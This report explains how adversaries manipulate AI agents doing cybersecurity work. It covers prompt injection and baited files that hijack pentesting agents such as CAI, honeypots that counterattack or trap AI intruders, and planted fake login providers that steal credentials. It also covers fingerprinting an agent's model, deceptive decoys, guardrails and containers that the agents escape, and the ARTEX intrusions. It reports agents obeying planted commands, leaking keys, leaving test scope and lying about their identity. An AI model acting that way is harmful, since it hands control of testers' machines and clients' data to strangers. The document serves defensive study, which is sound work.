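# Reliability of AI agents in cybersecurity work when adversaries control what they read

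## What do security agents read, and who controls it?

A security agent is an AI agent that does cybersecurity work, such as looking for weaknesses in a computer system, investigating a suspected intrusion or analysing malicious software. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses a tool, such as a network scanner or a log search, and ordinary software runs it. The result comes back as text, which the model reads before choosing the next step. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls the model's request a tool call and the returned text a tool observation.

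In security work, much of what an agent reads comes from an opponent. The replies of a server under attack, the records of a break-in and the contents of a malicious program all include text that someone hostile to the agent's task chose or could have chosen. An agent that reasons well can therefore still make mistakes because of what it read.

### One test and one investigation

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Suppose a company hires testers to examine a web server, and the testers give the job to an agent. The agent starts with a port scan, which lists the network services that answer on the machine. Many services reply with a banner, a short line giving the program's name and version. The model reads the banner, matches the version to a known flaw and picks an exploit, code that uses the flaw to get in. The agent then runs the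 exploit and reads the server's answer. If the answer looks like a successful break-in, the agent adds the weakness to its report; otherwise it tries another route. The model bases each decision on text that the target sent back.

Early systems of this kind only advised a person, who typed the commands. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) contrasts those copilots with newer agents that carry out the reconnaissance and the break-in themselves. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) distinguishes two agent designs. In the simpler one, a single model reads each result and picks the next action. In the other, one copy of the model summarises the tool's output, another adds the summary to a written store of findings and picks the next step, and a third writes the command. In this second design, a false banner can affect decisions long after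 the scan that fetched it, because the summary carries it into the store that later decisions draw on.

On the defending side, a security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor an organisation's logs and alerts. Incident response is the work of detecting, investigating, containing and repairing an intrusion. Suppose an alert reports that one internet address tried a few common passwords on hundreds of accounts and got into one of them. The agent searches the sign-in log for that address, looks the address up in a database of known attackers and checks what the account did next. It then classifies the alert as a true positive (a real attack) or a false positive (a false alarm). If it is a true positive, the next step is containment, such as locking the account or cutting a machine off from the network.

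Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the documentation of a commercial agent, describes much the same sequence up to the verdict and gives an average running time of 60 seconds. The agent first looks at the alert's details and ends the investigation there if it judges the risk low. For the remaining alerts, it checks addresses and file fingerprints against threat intelligence, reconstructs which program started which, and plans further searches based on what it finds. Ending some investigations early helps an intruder, because a false entry that makes an alert look harmless at first also prevents the later checks that might have exposed it.

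Microsoft documents a triage agent that closes alerts it classifies as false alarms and leaves incidents open for a human analyst when it classifies them as attacks. If the agent mistakes an attack for a false alarm, the attack therefore drops out of the queue, whereas an analyst reviews the opposite mistake. Vendors are more careful with containment. Google offers automated containment only as a preview. According to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*, fixed playbooks keep high-impact actions under analysts' control, though Google's announcement gave no detailed criteria for when containment needs human approval.

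### Why text from a stranger can steer the model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues write the probability of the next token as P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ). The tokens t₁ to tₙ come from the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's own earlier output and whatever the tools returned. The formula does not separate commands from other text, and any of these tokens can change the prediction.

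Developers mark each stretch of text with a role tag, such as system, user or tool, and train the model to give some roles more authority than others. The model should treat text with the tool tag as information, not as instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well this works inside OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b model. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity, using identical passages in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. In a test conversation about gardening, the classifiers identified passages of the model's own reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. The model was identifying the source of a passage by its style, and the tags had little effect.

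Attacks also succeed more often when this confusion is greater. In 1,000 attempts to make agents send out private data, Ye and colleagues found that the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. Tags therefore depend on how models have learned to respond to them, and don't block a stranger's commands. Models often ignore such commands, but nothing in their construction guarantees that they will.

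In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never treats the data as a command. David C sees no equivalent fix for language models and calls them "inherently confusable". The phrase refers to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program with high privileges that somebody with lower privileges tricks into using them. On this view, designers should limit what the model can do, because they cannot rule out that it will follow the wrong person's instructions.

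In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that an agent will read during its task, intending the agent to obey them. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. The applicant has no access to the model, but the recruiter's own system passes the text to the model. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model.

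Planted evidence is false information that contains no instruction but leads an agent to a wrong belief or action. Examples include a banner with a false version number and an invented log entry. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues argue that it works because agents have to rely on files and replies they cannot verify, and treat what they collect as valid context where a human operator might stop at an inconsistency. Most of their 15 techniques for disrupting attacking agents need no prompt injection. A defence that detects only hidden commands would therefore miss a large part of the problem.

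A honeypot is a decoy system set up to attract, detect and study intruders. It serves no production purpose, so any contact with it is suspect (*Optional Traps*, 2026). The same idea works for single pieces of data, such as canary credentials, which are fake passwords or keys that raise an alarm when used. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) dates honeypots made for AI agents to late 2024, when two groups added prompt injections to decoys at the same time. One group wanted visiting agents to reveal themselves, and the other wanted them to sabotage their own attack.

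### Who can write to each source

The table lists the main kinds of material that security agents read. The last column gives possible effects, not measured frequencies.

| Source | Who can write to it | What a false entry could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Server replies (banners, web pages, error messages) | The target's owner; an intruder who controls the server; users, where the site shows their posts | The agent attacks a program that is not there, or reports a weakness that does not exist |
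| Files on a target (settings, notes, stored passwords) | The owner and the machine's users; an intruder who has got in | A testing agent uses a canary credential and raises an alarm; an investigating agent blames the wrong account |
| Logs | The logging software, but with text that outsiders supply in some fields; an intruder with enough access can add or delete entries | The agent closes a real alert, or locks out an innocent user |
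| Malware samples | The malware's author, and anyone who repackages it | The agent calls a dangerous file harmless, or names the wrong culprit |
| Source code, with its comments and documentation | The project's developers, outside contributors and the authors of any packages it includes | The agent overlooks a flaw, or runs a hostile script while building the program |
| Public web pages (advisories, exploit code, forum posts) | Almost anyone | The agent runs a fake exploit on its own machine, or blocks a harmless address |
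| The organisation's own inventory of machines and accounts | Staff and discovery tools; an intruder with a staff account | The agent tests a machine outside the agreed scope, or accepts an intruder's machine as a known one |

One record can mix text from several writers, so the sources cannot simply be sorted into safe and unsafe. When someone tries to log in to a server, the server's software records the time and the visitor's address, but the visitor chooses the username. A visitor's software also supplies the "user agent", the line in a web request that describes the browser. These are attacker-controlled fields, meaning parts of a record whose text an outsider chooses. Pasquini and colleagues use the choices an attacking agent makes in such fields to help identify the model behind it. An intruder's text in these fields also enters the defender's logs, where a SOC agent may read it. The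 logs that Google's agent investigates by default include those of OpenSSH, a common remote-login program, and of several web proxies.

An organisation's own inventory can also be unreliable, because discovery tools often fill it with names that the machines report, and an intruder who controls a machine may control its entry. When an agent copies a hostile sentence into its own notes, the sentence appears to come from a more trustworthy source, unless the system records its provenance (where it originally came from).

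### Four results of manipulation

An agent may obey an instruction planted in hostile text that it reads. It then does something outside its assigned task, such as sending a file to a stranger, and the action often looks odd in the record.

The agent may instead treat a false statement as true in its later steps. This is harder to notice, because each step can be reasonable given the evidence. For example, an agent might wrongly close an alert after reading a forged maintenance notice, even though it followed a sensible procedure.

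A false lead can also waste an agent's effort. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues observed that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, all now old models, tended to follow one lead until they had exhausted it. A long detour could also push out what an agent had learned earlier, because an agent can hold only a limited amount of text at once. PentestGPT, an early penetration-testing tool, kept only its last five commands in its chat history.

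The last possibility is that the agent stops making progress. It may conclude that the target has no weakness, get stuck in a loop or refuse to go on. A refusal can come from the model's safety training, which a defender can trigger on purpose.

These results can overlap, as when an agent believes a false lead, uses its whole budget pursuing it and gives up. They also affect different people in different ways. A testing agent that stops early leaves its client with undiscovered weaknesses, while a stalled SOC agent gives an intruder more time inside the network. The defender's aims in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* are to stop, delay or detect the attacker. Detection may only require the agent to believe that a canary credential is real and use it, without any visible malfunction.

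### Who the opponent is

When the agent attacks, its opponent is the owner of the target. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues model this as a game in which the owner first places traps throughout the network, and the agent then explores without knowing which items are traps. The owner can change anything as long as real users can still work. When the agent defends, its opponent is the intruder, who is usually in a weaker position. An intruder can write only to the fields and machines within reach, and may be unable to change the genuine records around the false entries. A defending agent therefore has a better chance of finding independent evidence if it looks for it.

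Outsiders who neither own the target nor break into it can also interfere with a testing agent. *Counteroffensive AI*, a talk at the 2026 TROOPERS security conference, describes them leaving misleading text in the target's support tickets, forum posts or user profiles, where the agent may come across it.

An authorised tester can also run into defences built for criminals, because both send a server much the same requests and a trap in a file cannot distinguish between them. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues evaluated their defences against penetration-testing tools, and they released software that places the traps automatically, so any owner can install them. If the client does not know about the traps, or does not mention them, the test may describe the decoys and miss the real system's weaknesses. Some published traps also try to run code on the visitor's own machine, and a tester's machine may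 hold other clients' data.

### How widely organisations use such agents

Surveys from 2026 show that AI is common in security work, but most count every kind of AI tool, not only agents. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey of 444 practitioners by the training institute SANS, found that 79% used AI or machine-learning tools and 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. A second SANS survey, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), had 536 respondents. It found that 61% used AI in red-team work, in which security staff play the attacker, up from 33% a year earlier. Incident investigation was the most common use of AI, at 47%. All its respondents worked for organisations that already used AI or planned to, so these shares probably overstate AI use in the field as a whole. Only 7% called their deployment fully autonomous.

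The best figures on agents in the strict sense come from companies that sell them. Google reports that its triage agent has investigated more than 5 million alerts. Synack, a testing company, found that 87% of organisations were "planning, piloting, or using" agentic AI for penetration tests, a figure that counts those only planning to use it along with those already using it. A survey by its competitor Cobalt suggests more caution. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* reports that the share of organisations relying entirely on AI automation for testing fell from 29% in 2025 to 9% in 2026, and that 47% preferred a mix of people and AI. OODA Loop's *AI Decline?* describes the same 9% as organisations willing to rely on AI, so the drop may reflect a change in confidence more than in practice. Synack and Cobalt both sell testing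 that combines human experts with AI, so both have an interest in the results.

Experience with errors may explain some of the caution. In Bromiley's survey, about two-thirds of practitioners recalled an AI security tool leading their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% recalled this happening more than 20 times. The question did not separate a tool's own mistakes from those caused by an adversary.

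## How can a target take control of an agent that is testing it?

The owner of a hostile server cannot normally run programs on a computer that connects to it. An AI agent can make this possible, because the model that reads the server's replies also chooses the commands that run on the tester's computer.

The agent fetches a page from the target's server, the model takes the text as guidance on what to do next, and the agent's software runs the resulting tool call on the tester's machine with the agent's own privileges. Those privileges are usually broad in penetration testing, since many of the tools need administrator rights.

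### A takeover in under 20 seconds

Cybersecurity AI (CAI) is an open-source framework for building agents that attack and defend computer systems. Per Mannermaa Rynning, who works at Oracle, discovered that a web server could hijack CAI and reported the flaw to the developers. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) then demonstrated the attack in *Cybersecurity AI*. Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, which develops CAI, so the paper is partly a developer's account of a flaw in its own product.

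In the demonstration, the agent first requested the server's headers, the technical lines sent before a web page, and judged the service legitimate because they looked ordinary. It then fetched the page, which contained a note disguised as a system message. The note claimed that the page had a vulnerability and that any agent assigned to exploit it should run an encoded command. The agent reported that it had found a weakness, then decoded the command to see what it did. The command was a reverse shell, which makes a computer connect to someone else's machine and take commands from it. The agent prepared to run it as the next stage of the test, but the researchers stopped it. Otherwise, the server's owner would have controlled the tester's machine less than 20 seconds after first contact.

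The trick worked because CAI's instructions told the agent to exploit weaknesses automatically, so running a command it was given looked like progress. CAI also wrapped each server reply in markers telling the model to treat it as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the model took these markers as a sign that the text was trustworthy. The role-tag measurements by Ye and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that such markers have little effect either way.

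Another version got the agent to send its environment variables to the server. These are settings that programs receive from the operating system, and they often include secret keys. In this case, they included a key to a paid AI service. In another version, the agent wrote a complete remote-access program and saved it to disk.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tried 14 variants of seven types, ten times each.

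| Attack type | How the page gets a command to run | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | It tells the agent to run the command | 20 of 20 |
| Encoding | It gives the command in a code that the agent can decode | 39 of 40 |
| Shell variables | The command takes shape only when the shell fills in its variables | 19 of 20 |
| Delayed script | The agent saves a script and runs it later | 18 of 20 |
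| Look-alike characters | Unusual characters disguise the command | 17 of 20 |
| Python | The agent starts the command from inside a Python program | 8 of 10 |
| Comments | The instruction sits in a code comment or in documentation | 7 of 10 |

Of the 140 attempts, 128 (91.4%) succeeded. The paper also reports a success rate of 100%, but this means only that each of the 14 variants worked at least once.

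The researchers then added four layers of defence. CAI can run its tools in a container, an isolated environment that the tester can throw away afterwards. A filter scans fetched pages for signs of injection before the model reads them. Another check stops the agent from saving scripts that decode and run hidden commands. The last layer checks the model's input and output with both fixed patterns and a second AI model. When the researchers repeated the 140 attempts, none succeeded, and the checks added about 12 milliseconds on average.

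This retest shows that the defences stop the attacks they were built to stop. One rule blocks pages that combine a certain phrase with a certain piece of shell syntax, and both appear in the researchers' own test pages. An attacker who learns from failures would try something else. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed against such an attacker. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning call their own defences fragile and expect new model abilities to open new ways around them.

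A different weakness in CAI became public in December 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67511* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it 9.6 out of 10 and notes that no fix existed at the time. CAI's function for logging in to other machines removed dangerous characters from only some of the login details. According to OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, a target could leave fake login details for the agent to find. When the agent tried them, the computer running CAI would execute a command hidden in them. The attack only required the model to try a login it had found, which is normal in a penetration test, so it could work without the model obeying any instruction.

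### The first traps for AI intruders

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) had used the same method a year earlier to defend servers. It presented Mantis, a tool that runs decoy services next to a server's real ones. One decoy is a file server that accepts anonymous logins, and another is a login page vulnerable to SQL injection. Such flaws are common in hacking exercises, and models are trained on many write-ups of those exercises, so the researchers expected agents to attack the decoys first.

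Mantis sends an injection only after a visitor has exploited a decoy. The exploit is some evidence of bad intent, and the researchers found agents easier to steer once an attack seemed to be succeeding. The injected text presents a harmful command as the last step of the break-in, which worked better than telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Formatting codes hide the text from a person at a terminal or browser, while the model receives it in full.

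The defender can run Mantis in one of two modes. In the counterattack mode, the agent opens a reverse shell on the attacker's machine. Models often rejected a command that plainly did this, so Mantis has them download and run a script without reading it. The other mode is a tarpit, an endless tree of fake folders with names that suggest secrets. No agent that entered it turned back. Each level can list thousands of folders, which raises the attacker's costs because AI companies charge by the amount of text a model processes.

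Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis against three attacking agents running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The targets were three practice machines rated "very easy". This made the test hard for Mantis, because an agent could quickly find the real weakness instead. Without Mantis, the agents broke in on 60% to 100% of attempts, depending on the set-up. With it, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, and Mantis achieved its aim in about 95% of runs. It failed mostly when an agent made mistakes in attacking the decoy web page and moved on to the real service.

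Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, used injections to look for AI intruders on the open internet. They ran fake remote-login servers at 10 addresses for about three months, with injections in the login message, the output of common commands and some files. Ordinary attack scripts cannot answer a question written in English, so a sensible answer suggested either a language model or a person. Speed helped to tell the two apart, since the researchers' own GPT-4o agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds. Most ordinary scripts were just as fast, so speed alone would not have been enough to identify an agent.

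The servers recorded 8,130,731 interactions, and Reworr and Volkov identified eight potential AI agents. In one session, the visitor obeyed the injection with a median response time of 1.7 seconds. In another, the visitor also obeyed but often took more than 10 seconds between commands, which suggests a person was following the text's instructions. These figures can't be used to estimate the share of attackers that were AI agents, because a single visitor can produce many interactions and the method misses every agent that ignores the injection.

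### What has changed since 2024

Current models recognise many of these injections. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a published injection that asked the attacking agent which model it was running on. None of the 30 runs produced the true name, although some agents sent empty or made-up answers. The researchers also examined the agents' reasoning in the 21 runs where the lab's machine names had not revealed the trap. In all 21, the agent called the text a prompt injection while it was still attacking, and in 12 it went on to call the server a trap. An injection from 2024 may therefore alert the agent to the trap. Attackers who can keep adapting their text do better. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted only 66% of attacks at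 the largest number of tries.

A target can also take control without giving the agent any instructions. Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, found that injections like those in Mantis now mostly fail, so they left bait instead. One of their decoy servers offered encrypted passwords and the only program that could open them. The agent downloaded both and checked the program for malicious code. It found none, because the program contained only a programming error of the kind developers make by accident. When the program opened a data file that came with it, the file exploited this error and gave the researchers control of the environment where the agent ran its tools.

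They tried three such decoys on ten testing tools, which they had rebuilt in a common framework, with six models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The takeover succeeded in 97.8% of the 180 runs, even though the agents' instructions warned them that the environment was untrusted. In the few failures, the model had refused to start the penetration test at all. Each target contained little besides the bait, so the rate might be lower on a real server, where an agent would have other things to attack. Cracken, where the researchers work, also sells its own security-testing platform and so has an interest in finding weaknesses in free alternatives. The method would still be a serious problem if its success rate were somewhat lower.

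### Planted logins

In June 2026, Markus Vervier gave the TROOPERS talk about outsiders who leave misleading text for agents that run security tests. His biography from TROOPERS (2026) lists him as head of Persistent Security and a director of X41 D-Sec, which sells penetration tests.

The attack uses single sign-on, in which a website sends its visitors to another site, called an identity provider, to log in. An agent has to follow such redirects to test anything behind the login. *Oh Hai AI! Pwning AI Pentesters* (Vervier, 2026) describes a scenario in which a company with a public code repository runs an AI tester against its software before every release. An outsider mentions a fake identity provider in the repository's issues and comments. The agent finds this provider, decides it is worth testing, and enters the login details the company gave it.

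The fake provider records the details, which can include passwords, secret keys and one-time login codes. It then replies with a plausible error, such as an expired password, so that the agent tries others. Each target has its own label in the web address, so the attacker can see where the details came from. According to the abstract published by TROOPERS, an attacker could plant such references on 10,000 sites once and then collect logins for months. The abstract also describes a simpler demonstration in which an agent finds a file with a password hint on a practice network and tries the password everywhere.

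Vervier stresses in the slides that the planted text only gives false information, so this is not prompt injection. Vervier calls the problem "architectural, not a bug" and lists fixes that fail. A list of approved identity providers leaves out a company's own custom ones, and better instructions do not help the model find out who owns a web address. Asking a person to confirm each login would work, but the agent would no longer be autonomous.

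These objections are weaker in a planned test, and the abstract makes an exception for testers who know in advance what the target will look like. A client normally knows where its users log in and can give the tester those addresses beforehand. A short list of approved addresses would then stop the fake provider, though the agent might miss a genuine login service that nobody had documented. Vervier demonstrates the attack but gives no success rate, so it is unclear how often it works.

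### Identifying the attacker

A trap can work better if its owner knows which model the agent uses. The Mantis paper suggested identifying the model first and then choosing an injection to suit it. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini and colleagues, November 2026) describes a way to identify both the model and its harness, the software that surrounds the model and runs its tools.

Their honeypots offer something an agent wants, such as passwords or deployment keys, and make it do something revealing to get it. One asks for the model's name as part of the connection procedure. It then requires several pieces of writing, such as a log entry and a risk assessment, before it hands over the keys. The researchers call each such step a gate and define how well a gate g separates attackers as

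δ(g) = E[TV(g(A_c), g(A_c′))].

Here A_c and A_c′ are two different combinations of model and harness, and g(A_c) is the distribution of answers that A_c gives at the gate. TV is the total variation distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and E is the average over all pairs. The score δ is 0 if every combination has the same distribution of answers, and 1 if no two combinations ever give the same answer, so that a single answer is enough to tell them apart. The researchers cannot calculate δ directly, so they estimate it by running simulated attacks and having another AI agent try to sort the results by model.

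Agents often give a false name, usually that of a retired model such as GPT-4o. The method therefore takes the first valid name that is not on a list of common false ones. If there is none, it compares the agent's writing with samples from known models, using the frequency of short sequences of letters. The two steps together identified the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs on two honeypots. Most of this accuracy came from the names, since comparing the writing alone identified the right model in only 36% to 54% of runs.

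Harnesses differ in how they hide passwords from the model, how long they wait for a slow reply and whether they run several commands at once. A honeypot can observe the effects of all three differences, and one that did so correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs.

An attacker can tell an agent to lie about which model it uses. In a smaller test with six models and one task, agents obeyed in 92% of runs. Identification by name fell from 95% to 8%, but identification by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. A small trial on the internet also recorded real attacks, including one by an agent that said its model was DeepSeek-V4.1.

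### Consequences for an authorised test

The contract for a penetration test sets a scope, the list of systems that the testers may touch. An agent that enters a password at a fake identity provider has already gone outside that scope. A takeover is worse, because the owner of the trap can use the tester's machine to attack third parties, who then see the tester's address as the source. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini and colleagues audited 12 tools, seven of which had guardrails against unwanted actions. RedAmon, for example, bars its agent from about 150 sensitive web domains. None of the guardrails held, because they check the commands that the model proposes and not the traffic that leaves the machine. An intruder with a shell on the machine types commands directly, bypassing the guardrails.

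A takeover can also expose client data. In 11 of the 12 tools, the researchers could reach secrets such as keys for AI services or records of earlier work. RedAmon stored every user's full conversations, including passwords shared in the chat, and an intruder could retrieve them all. A company's data could therefore leak when its testers later examine someone else's hostile server. Vervier advises companies to give AI testers separate accounts and change the passwords as soon as a test ends. He also recommends searching user-written content for planted references.

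Containers gave less protection than their users might expect. The audit found a way from the agent's working environment to the tester's computer or its network in 10 of the 12 tools, three of which had no container. CAI, whose developers list containers as their first layer of defence, started its container with such wide privileges that the researchers had four ways out. In 10 tools, an intruder could also stay in the system after the tester reset the working environment and be present during the next client's test.

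### Should defenders strike back?

Counterattacks appeal to defenders because an automated intrusion can finish before anyone responds. Mantis works even if the owner does not know the server's real weaknesses. Access to the attacker's machine could show who is behind an attack and help stop it. Pasquini and colleagues released their audit with BlackSea, a free tool that uses baited files to defend a server. They mention active cyber conflict as one practical setting, where a military unit may have legal powers that a company lacks.

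The main objection to counterattacking is that the defender does not know who owns the machine running the agent. Authorised testers exploit decoys too, so Mantis could compromise a contractor the defender had hired. A criminal's agent may also be running on a hijacked computer, and then the counterattack harms another victim.

Pasquini and colleagues, who built Mantis, limited their experiments to isolated systems and acknowledged that hacking back raises legal and ethical problems. They also noted that a counterattack achieves little against a careful attacker who runs the agent in a tightly isolated environment. Careless users would suffer most, and the audit suggests that many testers are careless. Two of Mantis's three creators also worked on *Say Shibboleth*, where Pasquini and colleagues call such methods "a form of hack-back" and therefore not generally applicable. A criminal who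 controls a server can also use the published tools to bait the people who come to test it.

For most organisations these objections outweigh the benefits, particularly because tarpits and identification offer some of the same benefits without touching anyone else's machine. Even these defences can spoil an authorised test unless the client tells the testers where its decoys are. If the client also wants to test the decoys, it can tell only the person supervising the test, who can step in when the agent gets stuck.

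## How do decoys and planted evidence change what an attacking agent does and reports?

A defender can plant false evidence in the defended system, such as passwords that open nothing, fake web pages or decoy machines, without accessing the attacker's machine. An agent that believes this evidence may miss the real weakness or report a break-in that never happened. A false report helps a defender facing a criminal but harms a client who has paid for a security test.

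### Cloaks, honey and traps

In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues divide such deception into three kinds. A cloak hides something valuable or makes it look worthless, for example with a false log entry recording that the owner has fixed every known flaw. Honey is bait that exposes whoever takes it, such as a canary credential. A trap keeps the agent busy or stops it, for example with files that refer to each other in a circle.

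They identify seven weaknesses that make agents susceptible to deception. Four came up earlier: input that agents cannot check, limited memory, the habit of exhausting one lead before trying others, and safety training that can cause a refusal. Agents also favour well-known software flaws, which appear often in their training data, so a false version number works best when it matches a version with such a flaw. Models sometimes invent what they expect to find. Finally, models read some unusual characters that a screen does not show. If a fake password contains one, a model will often copy it differently from a person, so the owner can tell from the login attempt which of them used the password.

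Some of these effects were large in the tools of the time. PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, detected that it was going round a loop of files that supposedly led to a password, but kept going back to check whether it had missed something. After three rounds it began referring to hidden files that did not exist, and after eight, to hidden passwords. In another test, the researchers gave it a tempting folder with 250 more nested inside, and it consistently went all the way down over 20 trials. A list of more than 2,000 files slowed every later step 60-fold, because the agent kept the whole list in its history.

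Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also tested single clues on a larger scale, using 4,233 doctored files, banners and web pages, three attacking agents and four models. The clues worked in 55% to 68% of cases, depending on the model. A clue containing false information counted as successful once it entered the agent's notes, which is easier to achieve than changing the outcome of an attack. Wrapping the clue in an explicit prompt injection usually lowered the success rate because the models noticed the manipulation.

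To test complete attacks, the researchers ran PentestGPT with GPT-4o against 11 practice machines, three times with no defence and three times with ten planted clues on each machine. The agent never broke into a defended machine, which the paper's abstract reports as a 100% success rate for the defence. But the agent also failed to break into four of the machines when they had no defence, including both of the hard ones, so only the other seven could show an effect. The researchers had picked the clues from the combinations that worked best in the earlier test, and they assumed that nobody would step in when the agent got stuck.

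An attacker can warn the agent about such tricks. With instructions that described the defences, GPT-4o fell for only about 1% of the clues, but it also rejected 94% of the harmless material. The most balanced countermeasure, a majority vote among several detectors, cut the clues' success rate from 84% to 14% and rejected a quarter of the harmless material. An agent that meets many clues in one attack would still probably fall for at least one.

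Newer models seem to resist most fixed clues. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) planted 13 of them around 15 web applications, covering the same range of tactics as *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, and tested four attacking models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The attackers succeeded in 29 of the 60 combinations of model and application both with and without the clues. The attack records show that the agents ignored six clues, which were unrelated to what they were trying at the time, and dropped another five after one or two checks. The last two failed because the agents already had a working route into the real application.

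### Decoys that respond to the agent

The system that Wang, Zhao and colleagues built, also called AgentSnare, is designed to survive those checks. A small program in front of the web application advertises a maintenance login in places where testers usually look, such as comments in the page's code. The login leads to a fake operating system, and most of its files don't exist until the agent tries to open them. A small language model then writes the file to fit what the agent has been looking for. Ordinary software checks that the new file doesn't contradict anything the agent has already seen, then stores it so the agent finds the same contents if it comes back.

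To train the small model, the researchers had a larger model play the attacker. At each step, they generated several decoys, simulated the attacker's next moves after each, and kept the decoy that most often led the attacker to continue exploring.

The attackers had three tries at each application, with up to 200 tool calls per try. Cowrie, an established honeypot with a prepared fake command line, reduced the number of successful combinations from 29 to 19. HoneyLLMd, which uses a language model to write its replies, reduced it to 13. With AgentSnare, no attacker exploited a real application, and 49.9% of all tool calls went to the decoy.

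Keeping the fake system consistent seems to matter more than the strength of the model that writes the decoys. In a separate test, a fifth attacking model broke into six of the 15 applications when they had no defence. It broke into four when GPT-6 Luna, a much stronger model than AgentSnare's own, wrote each reply afresh. It broke into only one when GPT-6 Luna worked with the software that keeps the fake system consistent.

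In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) tested another system that adapts to the attacker, but found a much smaller effect. Their practice application had one real weakness, an SQL injection, and a separate fake endpoint (an address where an application accepts requests). A language model writes the fake endpoint's replies and makes them more promising as the agent persists. Eventually, its replies state that privileged access requires an API key (the password a program uses to access a paid online service), so that the agent will try its own.

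Eight attacking agents, each with two models, made three attempts per setting. They reached the real weakness in 46 of 48 runs (95.8%) without a defence and in 38 of 48 (79.2%) with AgentTrap. In nine of the AgentTrap runs (18.8%), the agent handed over its key. All nine involved CAI or another open-source tool, PentestAgent, and these two tools also account for six of the eight break-ins that AgentTrap prevented. The decoy had little effect on the other six tools.

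AgentTrap's preliminary evaluation covers one weakness, with three runs per setting, and its creators plan a broader one. Its figures do not show that AgentSnare is the better system, because the two were tested on very different targets. Nearly every undefended run succeeded against AgentTrap's single weakness, whereas about half of the attackers failed against AgentSnare's applications even with no defence. Both systems also leave the real weakness reachable. AgentSnare's attackers still sent some requests to the real application, and an attacker allowed more than 200 tool calls would have more chances to succeed there.

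### ARTEX, an attacking agent in real use

Criminals and government hackers now use agents like the ones in these tests. ARTEX, an open-source framework released in July 2026, uses several AI agents to carry out a penetration test, from the first scan to copying out data, with little human input. IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026) traces ARTEX's first known misuse to breaches at South Korean financial institutions. By the end of October, Google's threat-intelligence group and Mandiant, Google's security firm, had published advice on "machine-speed intrusions" with such tools in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026).

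Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes the best-known case. A group aligned with the Chinese state, which Microsoft calls Storm-0940, took over the identities of cloud applications belonging to ConnectWise, a maker of IT management software, and used them to enter other organisations' Microsoft 365 accounts. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Microsoft's figure of more than 2,250 organisations' accounts, at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports Microsoft's statement that most of the targeting failed. In several cases, though, the group went from first contact to privileged access in under three hours.

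ARTEX's author withdrew it on 8 October. Copies and a paid edition remain in use, according to an FBI alert described in YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026), and one copy contained a backdoor. An attack that takes three hours may leave defenders no time to fix a flaw after they discover it, so they need something that still protects the application when the exploit works.

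### Moving the attacker to a copy

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, use decoys as tripwires. When a visitor touches one, a router sends all of that visitor's later requests to a copy of the application. The visitor may still find and exploit the real flaw, but only on the copy.

Two Claude Opus 4.8 agents prepare the defence before any attack. One reads the application's code and lists up to ten places where an attack seems likely. The other uses the list to plan fake pages and endpoints, hints that lead to them, and fake credentials. Neither knows which flaw the attacker will have to find. The planning costs about $2 and takes 7 to 16 minutes per application.

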